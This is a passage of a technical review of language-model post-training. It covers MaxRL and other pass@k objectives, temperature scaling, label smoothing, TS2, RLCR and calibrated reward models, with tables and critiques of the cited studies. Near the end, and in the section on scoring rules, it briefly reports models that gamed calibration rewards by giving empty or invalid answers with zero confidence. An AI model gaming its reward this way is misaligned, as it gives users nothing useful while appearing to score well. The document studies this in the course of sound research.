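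Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT, rather than reinforcement learning, limits exploration. But SFT may instead have already achieved most of the available gain in pass@32, leaving little for reinforcement learning to add. When SFT used about 23 different solutions per problem instead of one, it beat direct reinforcement learning on both pass@8 and pass@32. Direct reinforcement learning also helped less on competition problems, and some runs from early checkpoints did not improve at all. The reported results exclude those runs.

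### Training for many attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the average success rate, so improving from 90% to 100% on one problem counts as much as improving from 0% to 10% on another. The first improvement is usually easier because the model already solves that problem most of the time. Several newer methods therefore give more weight to problems the model rarely solves.

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximize the average logarithm of the success rate p. Their method, MaxRL, rests on the expansion

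ln p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. Because ln p equals minus the sum of (1 − p)^k / k over all k ≥ 1, raising ln p raises a weighted mixture of pass@1, pass@2 and so on. The slope of ln p is 1/p, so an improvement of one percentage point counts 19 times as much on a problem with a 5% success rate as on one with a 95% rate. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives these two problems equal weight.

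In practice, MaxRL divides the learning signal for each problem by the number of successful attempts instead of the total number. A problem with no successes still provides no learning signal, so the method approaches the full mixture only as the number of attempts grows.

Tajwar and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on grade-school problems for 50 epochs, with 128 attempts per problem. The table compares MaxRL with GRPO and with PKPO, an earlier method that optimized pass@16 directly in this experiment.

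| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.3% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| PKPO | 30.7% | 53.6% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 33.2% | 60.3% | 83.4% |

All three training methods improved pass@1 over the original model, but GRPO's pass@k fell far below the original's at large k. In another experiment, two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL had better pass@k than both the base model and GRPO in seven of eight combinations of model and test. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always cause the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found.

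Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, worked out what training for pass@k does when the objective includes a KL penalty. The best policy is the same as in ordinary training, except that the reward for a correct response is multiplied by

k(1 − p*)^(k − 1)

where p* is the problem's success rate after training. For k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 at a success rate of 10% and 0.004 at a rate of 90%. With a penalty strength β of 0.5, the optimal success rates for an easy and a hard problem are as follows.

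| Before training | After training for pass@1 | After training for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 34% |
| 80% | 97% | 81% |

Training for pass@4 lowers accuracy on the easy problem and raises it on the hard one. Average pass@1 over the two problems drops from 0.62 to 0.57, but average pass@4 rises from 0.87 to 0.91.

The formula gives all correct responses to a problem the same multiplier, so their odds relative to each other are the same as in the reference model. The objective preserves variety by changing the model little on easy problems, but it does not specifically reward finding a different solution.

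Matrenok and colleagues tested their method on AIME 2026, a competition held after both models they trained had been released. Training for pass@1 gave larger gains when the evaluation allowed few attempts per problem, but training for pass@2 or pass@4 overtook it as the number of attempts grew. One version of the method needed only one new response per problem at each step, because the researchers had estimated the original success rates before training. This version performed about as well as PKPO on the hardest validation problems.

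### Lucky guesses and rare solutions

Tajwar and colleagues sampled 4,096 responses to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 23 of them at least once. The GRPO version also solved 23, including one that the base model had missed, but it missed one that the base model had solved. The MaxRL version solved 27, including every problem that either of the other two had solved and three that neither had.

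The evidence for those three problems is 15 correct responses out of 12,288, or 0.12%. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would be right 0.1% of the time and produce about 12 correct responses. With 4,096 guesses per problem, blind guessing would produce at least one correct answer on about 98% of the competition's problems.

The models evidently don't guess evenly among the thousand possible answers, because the base and GRPO models had no success on the same three problems in 12,288 attempts each. MaxRL changed the distribution of answers, but it also preserves more entropy than GRPO, so it may have got some right only by spreading its guesses over more numbers.

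As further evidence of new abilities, Tajwar and colleagues report that the 15 correct responses had much higher perplexity under the base and GRPO models than 15 incorrect responses from the base model. This comparison is weak, because a model usually assigns higher perplexity to another model's text than to its own. Comparing the correct responses with MaxRL's incorrect responses to the same problems would be fairer. Reading the 15 solutions would show whether the reasoning was sound.

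No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a base model is unable to solve a problem. After 16 failures, a true success rate of up to 17% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. After 64, the limit is about 4.6%, and after 4,096 it is 0.07%.

Tajwar and colleagues therefore ask which problems a model can solve with a large but limited amount of computation. That depends on whether anything can recognize a correct solution. When they took the most common of the 4,096 answers to each AIME 2025 problem, the base and GRPO models got seven problems right and MaxRL got eight, even though the samples included correct answers to at least 23. One success in thousands of attempts can be useful for a computer program with good tests or a proof that software can check. A person who has to judge each answer would gain much more from raising the success rate from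 one in 10,000 to one in ten, even if the base model could technically already solve the problem.

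## Can calibration and variety be restored without losing the gains?

Developers can often restore a fine-tuned model's calibration with little loss of accuracy, especially on questions like those they use for the repair. Restoring variety takes different methods, and the evidence that those methods preserve quality is weaker.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling leaves the model's weights alone. A developer collects questions with known answers, finds the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on them, and uses it when reading the model's confidence. Model B in the earlier example gives one token 99% and another 1%, so their logits differ by ln 99, or 4.60. The true odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a difference of 0.85. The temperature that corrects Model B is therefore

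T = 4.60 / 0.85 ≈ 5.4

At this temperature the probabilities become 0.70 and 0.30, and the expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.29 to zero. The same token still ranks first, so accuracy stays at 70%. According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling often works better than label smoothing and similar changes to training. It requires logits and answers marked right or wrong, whereas copying the model's answer into the user's message requires neither.

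A single temperature can't correct a model's confidence on tasks where it is miscalibrated by different amounts. Suppose Model B is also 99% confident on a second kind of question, where it is right 90% of the time. The best temperature for these questions is 2.1, and using 5.4, the best temperature for the first kind, would make the model underconfident by 20 percentage points. Fitting one temperature to equal numbers of both kinds gives 3.3, which makes the model 80% confident on every question. Overall accuracy is also 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero, even though confidence is 10 points too high on the first kind and 10 points too low on the second.

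*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting a separate temperature for each model and dataset. This works only if the developer knows which task a question belongs to and has marked answers for that task.

Temperature scaling also can't restore a lost confidence ranking. With two options per question, it changes the confidence values but not their order, so the AUROC stays the same. With more options, the order can change, but the temperature still adds no information about which answers are right.

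A model with extreme confidence can still rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. Xie and colleagues sorted Qwen3-4B-Instruct's answers to yes-or-no questions into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the groups the average confidence rounded to 1.000, but accuracy rose from 64.5% in the lowest of those nine to 99.7% in the highest. Remapping could turn such scores into realistic probabilities.

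A temperature that corrects confidence in a short answer can ruin generated text. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 0.01 equally, a temperature of 5.4 raises the unsuitable tokens' total probability above 99%. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 12 models at temperatures from 0.5 to 5, on prompts whose outputs should follow a given distribution. For most models, the share of valid outputs held steady up to 1.5 and collapsed at higher temperatures. Even when the best temperature for each prompt was chosen after the results were known, ten of the models matched the target less closely than their fine-tuned versions did.

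Temperature is also a weak tool for restoring variety, because it only flattens or sharpens the model's existing probability distribution. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) cites earlier evidence that temperature correlates only very weakly with creativity.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It takes a share β of the probability away from the recorded token and spreads it evenly over all K tokens in the vocabulary:

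L = −Σᵥ [(1 − β) y(v) + β / K] ln p(v)

where y(v) is 1 for the recorded token and 0 for the others. In ordinary SFT β is zero, and a wider logit gap always lowers the training loss. With two options and a β of 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05, so the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.9.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing (β = 0.1). The table shows the resulting ECE on MMLU.

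| Model | Alpaca | Tülu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

MMLU accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. ECE also fell on two other benchmarks, although one set of those results is identical for Mistral and Gemma, which is probably a copying error.

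Smoothing applies the same correction to every token, however uncertain the next token is. If two possible next tokens have true probabilities of 70% and 30%, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model predicts 68% and 32%, so a large β can make a calibrated model underconfident. Smoothing also needs the logits of the whole vocabulary, which take a lot of memory. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote a program that reduced the memory for one batch from 28,000 to 1,164 megabytes.

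In Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, smoothing helped less than in the 8-billion-parameter model. Huang, Lu and Zeng explain this by the size of the internal vector from which a model computes its logits. If the vector has D dimensions and its entries are bounded, the largest possible logit gap grows with √D. They derive a minimum entropy that, for a large vocabulary of V tokens, grows roughly as

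V × e^(−ρ√D)

where ρ depends on the bounds on the vector and the output weights. A model with a small D and a large V therefore has less room to become overconfident, and smoothing can correct only overconfidence.

Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this explanation well. It has a D of 2,304 and a vocabulary of about 256,000, yet it was the most overconfident model on MMLU and gained the most from smoothing. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to a cap on Gemma's logits. But a cap shrinks the gaps between logits, which should make a model less confident.

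### Losses that preserve variety

Label smoothing raises the probability of unsuitable tokens along with suitable ones. With a β of 0.1, a model that minimized the loss would spread about a tenth of its probability at each step across the whole vocabulary. That does little harm when a test compares only the letters A to D, but it could spoil sampled text.

Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *TS2*, designed a loss that aims to keep only plausible alternatives. During training it replaces softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold τ from each logit and sets negative results to zero:

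p(i) = max(uᵢ − τ, 0)

The threshold makes the probabilities sum to 1. For logits of 2.0, 1.6 and 0, the threshold is 1.3 and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Once the recorded token's logit is at least 1 above all the others, sparsemax gives it a probability of 1 and the sparsemax loss stops pushing the logits apart. Generation uses softmax again, which gives the lower of two tokens a probability of 0.27 when their logits differ by 1.

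Thousands of unsuitable tokens with logits only slightly lower than those of suitable tokens would still have a large total probability under softmax. TS2 therefore penalizes the softmax probability of tokens that sparsemax sets to zero, except the recorded token. When sparsemax keeps only the recorded token, this penalty is the same as ordinary cross-entropy, so training again pushes the model somewhat toward certainty.

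The researchers compared TS2 with cross-entropy and with GEM, an earlier loss that encourages entropy. For each chat prompt, they sampled 32 responses, used a reward model to pick the best one, and compared it with a GPT-4 response. They measured variety as 100 minus a score for overlap between responses.

| Loss | Llama 3.1 8B: win rate | Llama 3.1 8B: variety | Qwen2 7B: win rate | Qwen2 7B: variety |
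|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.8% | 47.0 | 31.4% | 16.8 |
| GEM | 31.5% | 49.8 | 33.9% | 31.2 |
| TS2 | 33.1% | 53.9 | 37.5% | 39.0 |

TS2 also had the best pass@100 on HumanEval programming problems with Llama, 87.0% against 83.4% for GEM. These gains are useful to anyone who can generate many responses and select the best. They don't show that a typical single response is as good, because picking the best of 32 favors a model whose responses vary.

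The reported gains in knowledge are much less convincing. On six benchmarks, the Llama model scored 88.9% with TS2 and 75.7% with GEM when allowed 32 attempts, but most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice. Random guessing among four options would find the right one at least once in 32 attempts more than 99.9% of the time, so a higher score may only mean that the answers were more scattered. An ablation also shows that variety alone isn't enough, since removing the penalty on unsuitable tokens greatly increased variety but caused the win rate to collapse.

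### Rewards for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for stating an accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and then a confidence q. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. If one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, stating the true probability earns 0.36 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Stating 0.99 for the better answer earns only 0.21.

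Not every proper scoring rule works this way. If a logarithmic score replaces the squared error, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns more than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.65. In an artificial prediction task, a model trained with this reward almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. The same reward didn't cause a collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

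The main experiments used the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The classifier in the table is a second model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Unfamiliar tasks are those outside the training data.

| Training | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: ECE | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA comparison) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
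| HotpotQA, correctness reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (mathematics comparison) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, correctness reward plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, SFT then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

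On familiar tasks, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with the correctness reward. It also improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks, but its ECE there was still high, at above 0.2. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA was right only 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, compared with 0.88 under the correctness reward. The base model's high ECE doesn't contradict the finding that base models are calibrated, because this experiment measured stated confidence rather than the share of sampled answers that agree.

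RLCR also improved discrimination, raising AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.50 under the correctness reward to 0.69. The improvement was smaller in Qwen3-8B, where AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58 and ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. This fits the result of Wang, Luo and colleagues, who lowered the same model's ECE without improving its discrimination.

The low accuracy after SFT and RLCR on mathematics was mostly due to formatting. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 43.8% to 49.8%.

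### Calibrated reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often has no answer key to check confidence against, so Leng and colleagues corrected the reward model's preference for confident responses. Their method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on two copies of the same response, one stating high confidence and the other low. The reward model learns to score the high-confidence copy higher if people preferred the response and lower if they rejected it.

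PPO-C, their other method, keeps the reward model and adjusts its scores:

adjusted score = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the response without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, stating full confidence adds a point and stating zero confidence subtracts one.

Llama 3 8B's average ECE on six test sets, answered without reasoning, was 0.41 after ordinary RLHF, 0.37 with PPO-M and 0.33 with PPO-C. Accuracy changed little, at 54.1%, 54.4% and 53.6%, respectively. Scores for general conversation also changed little, from 8.00 out of 10 after ordinary RLHF to 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

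AUROC hardly improved, staying between 0.54 and 0.56. This may be because PPO-C's adjusted score is linear in s, so the best stated confidence is always 0 or 1, even when the response has a 70% chance of being good. Unlike the squared error in RLCR, this adjustment is not a proper scoring rule.

### Fine-tuning again after reinforcement learning

A developer can also add a round of SFT after reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and cut its average ECE to 0.034. They call the method self-distillation, which means training a model on its own output, but they did that only for grade-school mathematics and trivia. For four classification tasks, they trained on the datasets' correct answers. The 0.034 average covers both groups of tasks, so only separate averages can show where the improvements came from.

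| Model | Four classification tasks: accuracy | Four classification tasks: ECE | Three open-ended tasks: accuracy | Three open-ended tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 82.0% | 0.165 | 73.1% | 0.161 |
| SFT | 88.7% | 0.022 | 73.1% | 0.049 |
| GRPO | 85.5% | 0.139 | 74.0% | 0.131 |
| DPO | 87.5% | 0.120 | 73.0% | 0.114 |

All of SFT's gain in accuracy came from the classification tasks. On the open-ended tasks, calibration improved but average accuracy did not change. For these tasks, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The training data included both correct and incorrect answers for the model to judge, so it could learn from the labels how often it is wrong, which it could not learn from correct answers alone.

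Self-distillation mainly protected accuracy. Training on the original solutions to the mathematics problems lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

SFT had the lowest ECE on all seven tasks, so the ranking doesn't depend on how the average weights them. Xie and colleagues tested the model only on the tasks it was trained on, however, so the ranking may not hold on unfamiliar ones. The comparison also puts reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO) at a disadvantage. The GRPO reward for judging an answer was 1 or 0, which favors always giving the more likely verdict. For open-ended questions, the rejected response in each DPO pair was an empty string, so the model learned little about telling right answers from wrong ones. DPO also processed half as many training prompts as SFT.

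Temperature scaling might have achieved much of the reduction in ECE without retraining, but Xie and colleagues don't report that comparison. But SFT did more than rescale confidence, because average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879.

The repaired confidence was more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues had the model do so whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Before SFT, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

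In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) also improved the calibration of preference-tuned models by fine-tuning them on questions and answers from a particular subject. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 14–20% to 2–7%. For longer training, they grouped questions by the model's confidence and added a penalty for the gap between that confidence and the model's accuracy within each group.

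### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and calibration?

Xiao and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration trade off above a threshold, which they define as the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. They call models above it "non-calibratable". But a model with 80% accuracy could give each chosen answer a confidence of 0.8 and divide the other 0.2 among the alternatives. This would bring the ECE of its chosen answers to zero without changing its choices or accuracy. If a particular kind of training can't achieve this, the limit comes from the training method.

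Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the conflict occurs during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a problem in half its attempts, with a confidence of 0.9 in the right attempts and 0.8 in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.85, which is 35 percentage points above its accuracy. Making confident attempts rarer would lower the average, but it would also make right attempts rarer, since the right attempts are the more confident ones.

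Their proof treats accuracy as a fixed target when it calculates how to improve calibration. In the example, if accuracy rises to 60%, average confidence rises only to 0.86, and the gap narrows to 26 points. Improving accuracy can therefore improve calibration even when a model is overconfident.

In their experiments, RLCR and another combined method improved Qwen3-8B's calibration on a mathematics competition but were less accurate than ordinary GRPO. Ma and colleagues therefore gave separate rewards to the reasoning and to the stated confidence. The confidence reward used both the correctness of each attempt and the group's average correctness. The group average is a steadier signal, but on its own it would teach the model to give right and wrong attempts at the same problem equal confidence. Over five mathematics tests, their method matched GRPO's accuracy, beat RLCR's by 4.3% and reduced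 ECE from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

Damani and colleagues got a different result when they separated the two goals. They took a model already trained for correctness and applied a calibration reward only to its confidence and the analysis before it. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, almost the same as with RLCR, but ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. The starting points and tasks differ, so these studies don't settle whether separate rewards are better.

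Rewarding calibration alone can destroy accuracy. When Damani and colleagues applied such a reward to the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its ECE and accuracy were both zero.

Calibration also lowers the accuracy of single samples when confidence means the share of sampled answers that agree. In the earlier 60/40 example, a calibrated model's single samples are right 52% of the time, compared with 60% if the model always gave the likelier answer. A developer can avoid this loss by keeping the distribution calibrated and giving users the most common answer, although finding that answer takes many samples when the reasoning is long. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest training for calibration and using a decoding method to find high-reward answers.

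### Calibration and variety need separate repairs

A model can be calibrated without giving varied answers. In the 60/40 example, a model that always gives the better answer and states a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but all its samples have the same meaning. RLCR favors this behavior, so there is no reason to expect it to restore variety.

Variety doesn't ensure calibration, since a model can word the same wrong answer in many ways. Verbalized Sampling and entropy bonuses can make answers more varied, but neither directly trains a model's confidence to match its accuracy. Xu, Pillai and colleagues call the probabilities from TS2 calibrated, but they don't report a calibration error for their main experiments. Huang, Lu and Zeng measured calibration and accuracy, but not the variety of generated text.

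The goals of calibration and variety coincide when the correct output is a distribution. A model that simulates a fair die should give each number one sixth of the time, and training it toward those frequencies improves its calibration and variety. SFT on individual people's survey answers works in the same way. In a trivia quiz, however, giving more varied answers usually means getting more of them wrong.
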